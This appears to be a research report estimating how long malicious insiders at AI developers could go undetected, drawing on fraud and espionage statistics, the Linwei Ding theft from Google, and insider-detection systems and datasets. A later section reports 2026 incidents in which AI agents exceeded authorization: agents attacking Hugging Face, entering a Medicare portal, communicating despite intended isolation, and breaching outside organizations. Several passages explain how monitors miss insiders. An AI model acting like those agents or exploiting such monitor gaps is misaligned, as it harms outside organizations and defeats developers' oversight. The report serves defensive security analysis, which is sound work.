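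In ACFE's data, the median duration of a fraud varied with how it was discovered. It was 6 months for frauds discovered through surveillance, 7 through automated monitoring and 8 through account reconciliation. It was 12 months for frauds discovered by accident or through tips, internal audits, management reviews or document examinations, 14 through confessions, 18 through external audits and 24 through notification by the police.

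These figures don't show that surveillance finds any given fraud four times as fast as the police do. The police may hear mainly about frauds that an organization's own checks have already missed, and surveillance may find the easy cases quickly but miss the difficult ones altogether. Because the figures count only detected frauds, a monitor that caught one fraud in 50, always in its first month, would have a very short median detection time but be of little use.

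ACFE also compared how long fraud went undetected in organizations with and without particular controls. Surprise audits were associated with the largest proportional difference, a median of 8 months with them and 16 without. The medians with and without other controls were 9 and 16 months for proactive data monitoring, 10 and 18 for management review, 8 and 12 for job rotation or compulsory holidays, and 12 and 17 for a hotline.

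These figures are also associations, so they don't establish that the controls sped up detection. Frauds took a median of 12 months to detect at organizations with a code of conduct and 18 months at those without one. A written code doesn't detect fraud by itself, so at least part of the difference probably comes from other things that well-run organizations do. Size may matter as well, since 52% of organizations with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. ACFE states that all 18 controls were associated with faster detection, but in its own figures the median was 12 months both with and without an employee support programme.

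Surprise audits and data monitoring are probably more useful than a code of conduct, because it is obvious how they could expose a fraud. But the survey cannot show how much of the eight-month difference an organization would gain by introducing surprise audits.

### Convicted and suspected spies

A spy usually wants the organization to carry on as normal, and so would someone who subverts an AI model. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre for personnel security, used open sources to build a database of espionage against the United States by its own citizens. The database covers cases from 1947 to 2001, plus one that began in 1942.

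Of 148 American espionage offenders, the authorities intercepted 39 at their first attempt. Another 30 spied for less than a year, 46 for between one and five years, and 33 for five years or more. The median is probably only a little over a year, but it includes the 39 stopped at their first attempt, who had no real period of undetected activity. Of the other 109, about 72% spied for at least a year and 30% for at least five.

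The authorities intercepted 27 of the 73 military offenders at their first attempt, but only 12 of the 75 civilians.

A spy's career can be shorter or longer than the time it takes to detect the spy. It is shorter if the spy stops and is exposed ten years later. It can be longer if investigators watch a known spy for months to gather evidence, because the espionage may continue during that time.

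Samples of spies also leave out some of the people who would matter most. Taylor and Snow (2010) used public information to record when American spies' activities began and ended, and they state that "undetected traitors are not included". They also left out foreign agents sent to penetrate national security organizations, unless those agents had become US citizens and been caught. Their sample therefore contains mostly insiders who turned to spying after taking the job, and few who took it in order to spy, though an AI developer would have to worry about both.

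Some spies went undetected for decades. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, recounts that John Walker spied on the US Navy for 20 years before he was caught in 1985. He had worked with the Navy's codes, so he could pass on secrets without anything going missing.

Investigators may take years to find the person responsible for even a terrible loss. According to a timeline of the Aldrich Ames case from KRDO, an American news station, the CIA and FBI learned in the late 1980s that Russia had arrested a number of double agents and executed some of them. The FBI began investigating Ames, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Moscow, in May 1993 and arrested him in February 1994. At least three years therefore passed between the first news of the losses and the investigation of Ames. The exact detection time is unclear from these dates because they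 do not show when the agencies first recognized the losses as the work of a traitor.

### Figures that include containment

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports a much shorter figure for insiders, an average of 67 days, but this is the time taken to contain an incident, not to detect it. A company could overlook an insider's act for five years and then take 67 days to limit the damage.

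Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations and analysed 7,490 incidents. Negligence caused 53% of the incidents, malicious insiders 27% and stolen credentials 20%. Only 13% took less than 30 days to contain. Because more than half of the incidents were careless mistakes, averages across all of them are a poor guide to how long someone who is hiding would go unnoticed.

The study's sponsor, DTEX, sells products for managing insider risk. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that the average time to contain an incident fell from 86 days in 2023 to 67 in 2025, and says that faster containment and mature insider-risk programmes reduced losses. The shorter containment time does not show that companies are noticing malicious insiders sooner.

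ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites IBM's widely reported finding that organizations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a data breach. This total does not show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the breach.

### Which group an AI developer's insider resembles

| Group and source | Cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All network intrusions, Mandiant | Investigations in 2025 | Median dwell time | 14 days |
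| Espionage intrusions, Mandiant | Part of the same investigations | Median dwell time | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers, Mandiant | Part of the same investigations | Median dwell time | 122 days |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions, Mandiant | Part of the same investigations | Mean dwell time | 393 days |
| Fraud at work, ACFE | 2,402 | Median duration before detection | 12 months |
| Financial-sector insider fraud, Cummings and colleagues | 47 of 67 insider cases | Mean time to detection | Almost 32 months |
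| American spies | 148 | Length of espionage | 47% under a year, including first attempts; 22% five years or more |
| Insider incidents, Ponemon | 7,490 | Mean time to contain | 67 days |
| Data breaches, IBM | Organizations with a breach | Mean time to identify and contain | 247 days |

The 14-day median is the least suitable of these figures for estimating how long a malicious insider at an AI developer could go unnoticed. It includes many outsiders who had to break in and many criminals who announced themselves, while the insider already has access and usually wants to stay hidden. Ponemon's 67 days is also unsuitable because it doesn't measure the time before detection. The remaining comparisons are espionage, fraud and the North Korean workers, and the best one depends on what the insider is doing.

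Someone who copies model weights for a foreign government is most like a spy. The 122-day median for espionage intrusions is relevant if the thief uses a stolen account or hidden software, though a trusted employee may go unnoticed longer. Judging by the American spies, a substantial minority of such people could continue for years. But a single theft of weights could be over in a day, and the developer might then learn of it only from old logs or because a copy appears elsewhere.

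The North Korean workers seem the closest match in role, because they are technical staff whom a company has hired and given access. But an employer can expose them just by finding out that they are not who they claimed to be, even if it has noticed nothing they did in its systems. That can't happen with an engineer who joined under their own name and was compromised later, so 122 days is probably too short for that engineer.

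Like a fraudster, an employee who alters training data has a legitimate reason to use the system and can make an improper entry look proper. Cummings and colleagues describe a case that is technically close to an engineer planting something in a training pipeline. A lead software developer at a credit card company guessed a colleague's password and added a backdoor to the company's rewards program. He collected about 46 million points and turned some of them into $300,000 before the company's fraud investigators caught him.

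Fraud differs from tampering with a dataset in the evidence it leaves. The developer's points were worth money, and every fraud in these studies involved something of value. Accountants can compare a company's books with its bank statements, and if money is missing, the two will not agree. A customer whose deposit disappears has good reason to complain. A dataset has no equivalent balance to check. If an engineer replaces 500 accurate examples with 500 misleading ones, the dataset stays the same size and no one loses money.

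Tips would probably be scarcer as well. Customers and vendors supply about a third of the tips in ACFE's survey, often because they can see an odd invoice or a missing payment. A user of a subverted model may receive a slightly slanted answer and have no reason to suspect it. Colleagues could still notice suspicious behaviour, but they would have fewer outward signs to go on. The most common warning sign in ACFE's survey, living beyond one's means, appeared in 39% of cases, and an insider who acts out of conviction might not show it.

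An AI developer has some advantages over the organizations in these samples. Engineers usually work in systems that record each code change and the account that made it, and colleagues often review changes before accepting them. Crude sabotage that ruins a training run could therefore be discovered within days. These advantages shrink when the insider's job is to write the data, because each change then looks authorized.

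A year is a more reasonable starting estimate than two weeks or two months for how long a trusted employee's deliberate, concealed act would go undetected. It is probably too short for subversion that causes no visible loss, but we can't tell from these studies by how much. Less than six months separated Claude Opus 4.6 from Opus 5, so an insider who went undetected for as long as the median fraudster could have tampered with the data for more than one model.

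The studies are an even weaker guide to AI agents. An agent does not accept bribes or live beyond its means, and a company may keep a complete record of every command it runs. An agent can also do in an hour what would take a human insider weeks, so it could be caught far sooner than in any of these samples and still do as much harm.

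## Recorded cases at AI developers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's confidential files for almost a year, and Google did not find out until 587 days after the first upload. This is the best-documented case of an insider at an AI developer, because the evidence came out at a criminal trial. Much less is known about the other cases. ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with training, an engineer in Beijing deleted another team's models, and in 2026 AI agents at several developers did things nobody had authorized.

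### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started at Google in May 2019, working on the software that runs the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's chips and the systems that link thousands of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he first uploaded some of this material to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued from time to time until 2 May 2023.

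According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on the trial, Ding had kept notes about his work since his first day. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup looking for a chief technology officer, and that month he uploaded 129 documents in one day. Over three months he uploaded nearly 600. Rongshu offered him the job in June, and he accepted without telling Google.

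He spent almost five months in China the following winter, helping Rongshu raise money while still a Google employee. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. On 24 November he presented it to investors in Beijing, at an event run by the startup incubator MiraclePlus, and advertised his experience building Google's systems in his slides. The incubator published a summary the next day that named him and Google.

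Google's first signal came from 66 other files that Ding, who was in China again, uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December. Security staff noticed the upload and, because some of the files contained information about employees, wondered whether he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no intention of leaving and had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

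About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. The Wire China dates the tip to the night of 28 December in one passage and 29 December in another, and prosecutors put it "on or about" the 29th. Google suspended Ding's access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

| Event | Date | Days since the first upload |
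|---|---|---|
| First upload | 21 May 2022 | 0 |
| Last of the early uploads | 2 May 2023 | 346 |
| Ding presents his company in Beijing | 24 November 2023 | 552 |
| Upload to a second account | 2 December 2023 | 560 |
| Google questions Ding | 8 December 2023 | 566 |
| Google finds the early uploads | About 29 December 2023 | 587 |
| FBI searches the personal accounts | 13 January 2024 | 602 |
| Prosecutors raise their count of the files | 4 February 2025 | 990 |

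The early uploads went undetected for 587 days, and the December upload for at most six days. The employee and the security team were the same in both cases, but the detection times are too far apart for an average to represent either.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after Fuller closed the case, during the three weeks between the interview and the tip. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

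Working out the full extent took even longer. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (March 2024) cited more than 500 confidential files, and the superseding indictment eleven months later cited more than 1,000. The FBI had searched the accounts before either indictment, so the increase may reflect the time needed to sort through the files, or a decision by prosecutors to include more of them.

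### Why Google's logs did not expose Ding sooner

Prosecutors said Google used software to monitor transfers out of its network, logged uploads to services such as Google Drive, and kept a database that combined employees' badge scans with their login locations. Automated tools and human analysts checked this information regularly.

Several explanations emerged at Ding's trial for why Google had missed him. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the monitoring software relied partly on contextual details, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. Ding's copies lacked those details, so the software was less likely to identify them as Google's property.

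Another explanation was volume, since the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to the testimony. Ding uploaded more than 1,200 documents in total. If each upload was one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million of the events recorded between his first and last early uploads. An analyst who read 1,000 randomly chosen events a day would have needed more than four years on average to find one of his uploads.

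The number of logged events better explains why analysts reading logs would miss Ding's uploads than why software that compares each employee with their own past activity would. His uploads came in batches, and 129 documents in a day may well have been unusual for him. It is impossible to tell from the trial evidence whether that was unusual enough to stand out among all of Google's engineers.

The location records should also have helped. Prosecutors said Google's system would raise an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. Ding had an intern scan his badge in California on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If so, a mismatch might usually have had a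 harmless explanation, which would have made it easier to ignore. The scans came seven months after the last of the early uploads, so they can't explain why Google missed those uploads at the time.

The badge records might have changed the outcome of the interview, though. Fuller called at 9 am California time, which was 1 am in China. He testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. The badge record for that day placed Ding in the office. Comparing it with what he saw on the call would have given Fuller a reason to doubt what he was told.

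When Google searched Ding's history at the end of December, it found records of uploads from 19 months earlier, so short log retention had not delayed detection. A search on 8 December would presumably have found the same records. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems a fair criticism of the December inquiry, which relied on Ding's own statement that he had deleted everything. But a better inquiry would have found the early uploads only 21 days sooner. For the first 566 of the 587 days, Google apparently had no reason to look at Ding in particular.

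Google had at least one earlier opportunity to detect Ding. In August 2023, he uploaded a video from his work computer and made it available to anyone with the link. Prosecutors alleged that it showed him presenting Google's technology as his own product. The computer's activity logs recorded the upload and, three days later, a MiraclePlus executive opening the video. These entries were useful at the trial, but they did not lead Google to him at the time.

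As in most studied fraud cases, software alone did not expose the insider. Google found the early uploads because Ding had publicly advertised his experience and someone passed this on. The information took about five weeks to reach the company. An insider who copied the same files but kept quiet would not have given an outsider the same chance to alert Google.

### The verdict against Ding

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the trade-secret convictions stand.

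On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing, so the conviction may still change. The US government has sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

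In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions can be true, because someone can be persistent without being skilful. If the first is right, an insider did not need much skill to go undetected at Google for 19 months, and a more capable one might last longer.

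Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes and that he had done nothing with them to harm Google. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or had opened the notes after uploading them. This helps explain the delay. Stolen files that nobody uses do not lead to a rival product or a suspiciously similar design, so the victim can discover the theft only from its own records.

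### An intern at ByteDance

The ByteDance case concerns sabotage rather than theft, and public accounts of it conflict. Some claims come from the company, some from the intern, and some from rumours that circulated before either had said much.

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August. According to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the company said he had maliciously interfered with training for a research project in its commercialization technology team. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰網, reports that in a notice to all staff on 5 November, ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code to attack the training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources.

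The company denied that he had affected its official projects, its online services or its large language models. The attack was rumoured to have involved more than 8,000 processors and cost more than $10 million, which the company called a serious exaggeration.

According to another rumour, which 聯合新聞網 attributed to Chinese media, the intern put damaging code into a shared model, the training results then rose and fell unpredictably, and a specialist team could not find the cause. If true, this account would be more informative about detection, because successful sabotage might look like this to engineers who know that something is wrong but do not suspect a colleague. But ByteDance's notice, as reported, mentioned only wasted resources, so the account should not be used as evidence of how long engineers searched for a fault.

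ByteDance sued the intern, and a Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024. The company asked for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. People inside the company said it sued partly because the intern had repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him.

He has since given a different account in an interview reported by Bloomberg in October 2026 and summarized in 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted this was wrong but described it as a kind of vigilante justice. Bloomberg had also seen a ruling that ordered him to forfeit all his wages and pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages the company had requested. ByteDance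 did not respond to a request for comment about the dismissal, according to the technology news site IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*.

The ruling supports the claim that the intern did something he was not allowed to do. As reported, it does not establish whether he tampered with training code over two months or stopped someone else's program. The difference matters here because people notice when a program they are running stops, even if they don't know who stopped it, whereas altered code can make an experiment fail in a way that looks like bad luck.

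The dates allow only a rough estimate of detection time. Depending on the exact dates, between 32 days (30 June to 1 August) and 91 days (1 June to 31 August) passed from the first act to the intern's dismissal. ByteDance must have recognized the interference before it dismissed him for it, so detection took at most 91 days and may have taken much less.

### A deleted training system in Beijing

An engineer at a technology company in Beijing caused far more obvious damage. In 2024 he was working on algorithms for its AI short-drama department. According to the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), the department told its staff three times between 23 July and 5 August to move their data to another group of servers, after which they would no longer be allowed to use the old ones. The engineer acknowledged the messages, but his old password still worked.

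On the afternoon of 3 September he logged in to the old servers and found none of his own department's data there. He ran a command to delete everything in a directory belonging to the AI games department, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed a fault and stopped the command after it had run for 17 hours. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes of data, including training material and the company's own models for generating 3D objects. The training system stopped working and the department had to suspend its research.

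Staff discovered the deletion in less than a day because it made the system unusable, but they were too late to prevent most of the harm. The company reported it to the police on 22 October, 49 days after the deletion began. Using the date of the police report as the detection date would overstate the time to detection by a factor of about 70.

The engineer said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers, and concluded that he was making room for it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

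If the prosecutors were right, the engineer's deletion was meant to free space on the old servers so that he could secretly run his acquaintance's model. Someone secretly using a company's computing power has no reason to want the system to fail. If the servers had had enough free space, he could have run the model without deleting anything, and the company might have taken longer to notice.

### AI agents in 2026

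The agents in the 2026 incidents count as insiders because they had legitimate access to their developers' computers, although no adversary had compromised them. The developers learned of most of these incidents well after they happened, and the public learned later still. The date of an announcement is often easier to establish than the date the company realized what its agent had done.

The clearest dates come from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack within five days of its start, and OpenAI identified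 its agents as the probable source within nine.

OpenAI's detection time of nine days is short by the standards of human insiders, but the attack had already been over for a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. If the agents began exchanging messages before 11 July, the unauthorized activity also began before then, and OpenAI took more than nine days to detect it.

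Another OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests it had configured incorrectly. The Anadolu Agency's report dates the earliest of these tests to April, so the announcement came between 91 and 120 days after the first breach. This is an upper limit on the detection time, because Anthropic had to know about the breaches before it could announce them. An incident with Google's Gemini in May was confirmed in September, between 93 and 152 days later, but it may also have been discovered earlier.

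These incidents came to light within about two months of each other, possibly because the attack on Hugging Face led other developers to search their old records. If so, the long intervals are partly a sign that companies had started looking.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are an imperfect guide to how long an agent could tamper with its developer's own models undetected. These agents entered other organizations' systems, and those organizations had their own staff and records and good reason to complain. An agent that alters its developer's training data may have no outside victim to notice.

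### How long each case went unnoticed

The table below lists eight intervals from seven cases, with Ding's uploads accounting for two. Where the date of recognition is unknown, the table gives the longest interval that the public dates allow.

| Case | First act | Recognition | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's early uploads, Google | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days |
| Ding's later upload, Google | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | At most 6 days |
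| Intern, ByteDance | June 2024 | By August 2024 | At most 91 days |
| Deleted training data, Beijing | 3 September 2024 | 4 September 2024 | About 17 hours |
| Agent in the Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 44 to 74 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Breaches during tests, Anthropic | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | At most 120 days |
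| Gemini incident, Google | May 2026 | By September 2026 | At most 152 days |

The seven cases in this table are too few and too unrepresentative to give a meaningful average. If they were independent, random examples of all the insider cases that AI developers eventually discover, each would be equally likely to fall above or below the true median, and the chance that all seven fell on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%. We could then be about 98% confident that the median lay between the shortest case, 17 hours, and the longest, 587 days. That range is too wide to be useful, and even 98% confidence in it is unjustified, because the cases are not a random sample. They became public through prosecutions, lawsuits and company announcements, and two of them come from the same developer in the same summer.

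Ding's case shows that a large company with extensive logs, automated monitoring and a dedicated security team can miss repeated theft by an employee for more than a year and a half. One case does not show that this is typical, and Google may have changed its monitoring since.

None of the seven cases is known to involve subversion, but this is only weak evidence that subversion is rare. If subversion made up 35% of all discovered cases, a random sample of seven would still include no examples of it about one time in 20. Ding copied documents, the Beijing engineer deleted files and the ByteDance intern disrupted training, so none of these cases shows whether a developer would notice a finished model with a hidden purpose.

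## Monitoring staff, accounts and AI agents

An AI developer can look for compromised insiders by logging what accounts do, checking what leaves the network, comparing each person's behaviour with normal behaviour, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes. It can also vet its staff and encourage them to report concerns. Most of these methods depend on the insider doing something unusual, so they work badly against someone whose harmful acts look like ordinary work. Automated detectors also raise many false alarms, because almost everyone they monitor is innocent.

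### Access and change logs

When an engineer opens a training dataset, an identity system checks who is signing in and the storage system checks whether that account has permission. Each system logs details such as the account, time, device and file. If the engineer edits the dataset, a change log also keeps the old and new versions, so a colleague can see which examples differ. Copying every log entry immediately to a separate server stops the engineer from deleting the evidence.

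Logs identify accounts rather than people, so an intruder's actions appear under the name of the employee whose password they stole. Logs also don't show why someone did something, and they don't record someone photographing a screen.

Even a complete log shortens detection time only if someone looks at the right part of it. Google had records of Linwei Ding's first uploads for 19 months before anyone searched for them.

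### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention software inspects files as they leave a laptop, an email account or the company's network. It checks each file against rules, such as a list of confidential labels, known file fingerprints or a maximum size. If a transfer breaks a rule, the software blocks it or alerts an analyst. It typically records the file, the destination and the rule broken.

An insider can often get around the rules by encrypting a file, retyping it or removing its labels, and Ding's copies lacked the details that Google's software relied on. A large volume of data is harder to hide. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) describes an employee at a financial firm who installed several virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) to send trading data past the firm's controls. The IT department caught the employee after noticing unusual numbers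 of files and transfers.

Volume matters even more for model weights, which can take up terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND recommends that developers facing capable state attackers use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, about as long as the CUSUM test in the earlier example took to detect a small change in behaviour. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

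Data loss prevention does nothing against sabotage or subversion carried out entirely inside the company, because no data has to leave.

### Comparing people with their past and their colleagues

Behaviour analytics software looks for activity that is unusual for a particular person. It can compare people with their own past, as in the earlier CUSUM example, but this misses an insider who was malicious from the start and can raise a false alarm when an honest employee changes projects. Comparing people with their colleagues avoids some of these problems but works badly for someone with a unique job.

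Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to search for suspicious access to documents, databases and internal websites (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). The system compares people with their colleagues. For each access, it makes one list of the people who have recently used the same resource and another of the employee's working contacts, taken from shared managers, meetings and code reviews.

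Neural networks turn each list into a vector, a row of numbers that represents a position in space. Google trains them on a year of real accesses, which it assumes are nearly all innocent, and on artificial ones made by pairing employees with resources that other people used. Training moves the two vectors closer together for real accesses and further apart for artificial ones. If both vectors have length 1, the suspicion score for a new access is

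score = 1 − a · c

where a is the vector for the resource, c is the vector for the employee, and a · c is their dot product, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. An engineer who opens a document that close colleagues use should score near 0, and one who opens a distant team's chip plans should score nearer 1.

The software then discards a high score if several employees with similar contacts did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. It combines each person's remaining scores over seven days and ranks people for analysts to investigate.

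The main weakness is that a harmful act can look exactly like the employee's normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching someone who misuses sensitive files directly related to their job, and say Google relies on other defences for that. This limitation would apply to an engineer who poisons a dataset they maintain or a researcher who copies their own team's model.

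### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two malicious people and about 50 of the 4,998 innocent ones. Analysts therefore receive about 52 flags, and only about 3.5% of them are right, even though the detector sounds very accurate.

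Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help, because two correct flags would still be mixed with 50 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false flags to five and make about a quarter of all flags correct.

Flagging individual events increases the number of false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day at a company that logs 10 million events a day. Analysts would soon start ignoring the alerts.

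Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the company adds a second detector that has the same error rates but uses different evidence, and investigates only the people both detectors flag. If the detectors' errors are independent, both will flag an innocent person with a probability of one in 10,000 (1% × 1%) and a malicious person with a probability of 81% (90% × 90%).

| Who the company investigates | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
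|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first detector flags | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Anyone either detector flags | 1.98 | 99 | 2% |
| Only people both flag, with independent errors | 1.62 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Only people both flag, if half of the innocent people flagged by one are also flagged by the other | 1.62 | 25 | 6% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the detectors being independent. An engineer with a deadline may work at night and open far more files than usual, which would set off both a detector based on login times and one based on file counts. A record of file access and a colleague's report are more likely to be independent.

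Requiring both signals also nearly doubles the chance of missing a given malicious person, from 10% to 19%. It may never flag some insiders, because a careless employee who pastes a password into a code change could leave only one signal.

Organizations sometimes have several warning signs without connecting them. Osterritter describes an engineer who downloaded company documents from abroad while on medical leave. After returning, the engineer downloaded more than 200 technical documents unrelated to their work and carried out two large bags of material in view of security cameras. The engineer was caught only by a random search at the airport.

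### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely release records of real insiders, so many researchers test their detectors on the CERT insider-threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains simulated logins, emails, file accesses, web visits and device connections for an invented organization. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), a study of insider detection, version 4.2 covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities between January 2010 and June 2011. Experts inserted 7,316 malicious activities and attributed them to 70 of the employees.

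That makes 7% of the staff malicious, compared with 0.04% in the example of two in 5,000. In the simulated organization, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 63 malicious insiders and about nine innocent people, so 87% of its flags would be correct. In the company of 5,000, only 3.5% of the same detector's flags were correct.

When researchers divide the data by person and day, the rate of malicious activity is lower, but results can still be poor. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested several combinations of evidence on 76,622 user-days, of which 966 were malicious. The most precise combination used only email, and about 22.5% of its alerts were correct. If only one user-day in 2,500 were malicious, about 1% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates. The paper wrongly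 describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be especially misleading because a program that never flagged anyone would be 98.7% accurate on those user-days. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a detector that learns only from normal behaviour. It achieved 96.61% accuracy across several versions of CERT, but a company can learn little from that figure about how many insiders it would find.

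The simulated staff are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that CERT generates innocent behaviour by random sampling, which cannot reproduce the variety they see among Google's employees, so detectors may raise fewer false alarms when tested on it than they would in real use. CERT is a particularly poor match for an AI laboratory, where researchers constantly start new experiments and move large files for legitimate reasons. It also has no records of code review or AI agents.

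### Newer simulated tests

For *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding dataset by having language models play the employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution. Each simulated organization had 20 people and ran for a month, and some of the models carried out attacks while continuing their routine work. Five security experts rated samples of the logs for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. The new data averaged 4.20, compared with 1.78 for CERT.

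Yu and colleagues tested four existing detectors on both datasets using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of attacks caught). A perfect score is 1. In the paper's detailed results, the detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. The averages in the abstract, 0.99 and 0.83, are higher than any of the corresponding scores.

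More importantly, three of the four detectors trained on CERT flagged everything when tested on the new data, innocent or not. A developer that bought a detector because of its CERT scores could have a similar problem, though it would presumably retrain the detector on its own records first. The new dataset has its own oddities. Employees played by one of the language models often worked until midnight because they were stuck revising the same documents.

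*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models as detectors of insider threats. The models read 2,904 records from 51 simulated days. Three insiders (one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious) produced 106 of those records. Eight of the models scored identically at picking out suspicious activity for a closer look, but their final judgements differed. Among models with equally accurate final judgements, some raised false alarms about 100 times as often as others at the earlier stage.

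Some of the attacks in this test would defeat a program that examines one account or one day at a time. In one, the insider copies files on one day, compresses them on another and moves them to cloud storage on a third. In another, the attacker telephones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. The weaker models flagged this attack but identified the employee as the attacker. These examples are useful for showing how detectors fail, but a perfect score on three invented insiders is weak evidence that a detector would catch real ones.

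### Google's test with volunteers

Google tested Facade on its workforce of more than 100,000. Fifteen employees posed as malicious insiders and spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work, using the access they already had. One scenario targeted the company's AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights.

When Google limited itself to ten investigations a day, Facade found three or four of the 15. The company reports a false alarm rate below 0.01%, which is impressive, but a system can rarely flag innocent people and still miss most insiders.

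At ten investigations a day, analysts would have carried out about 140 over the two weeks, so at least 97% would have been of people who weren't taking part. Real insiders are probably rarer than 15 in two weeks, which would make the proportion even higher.

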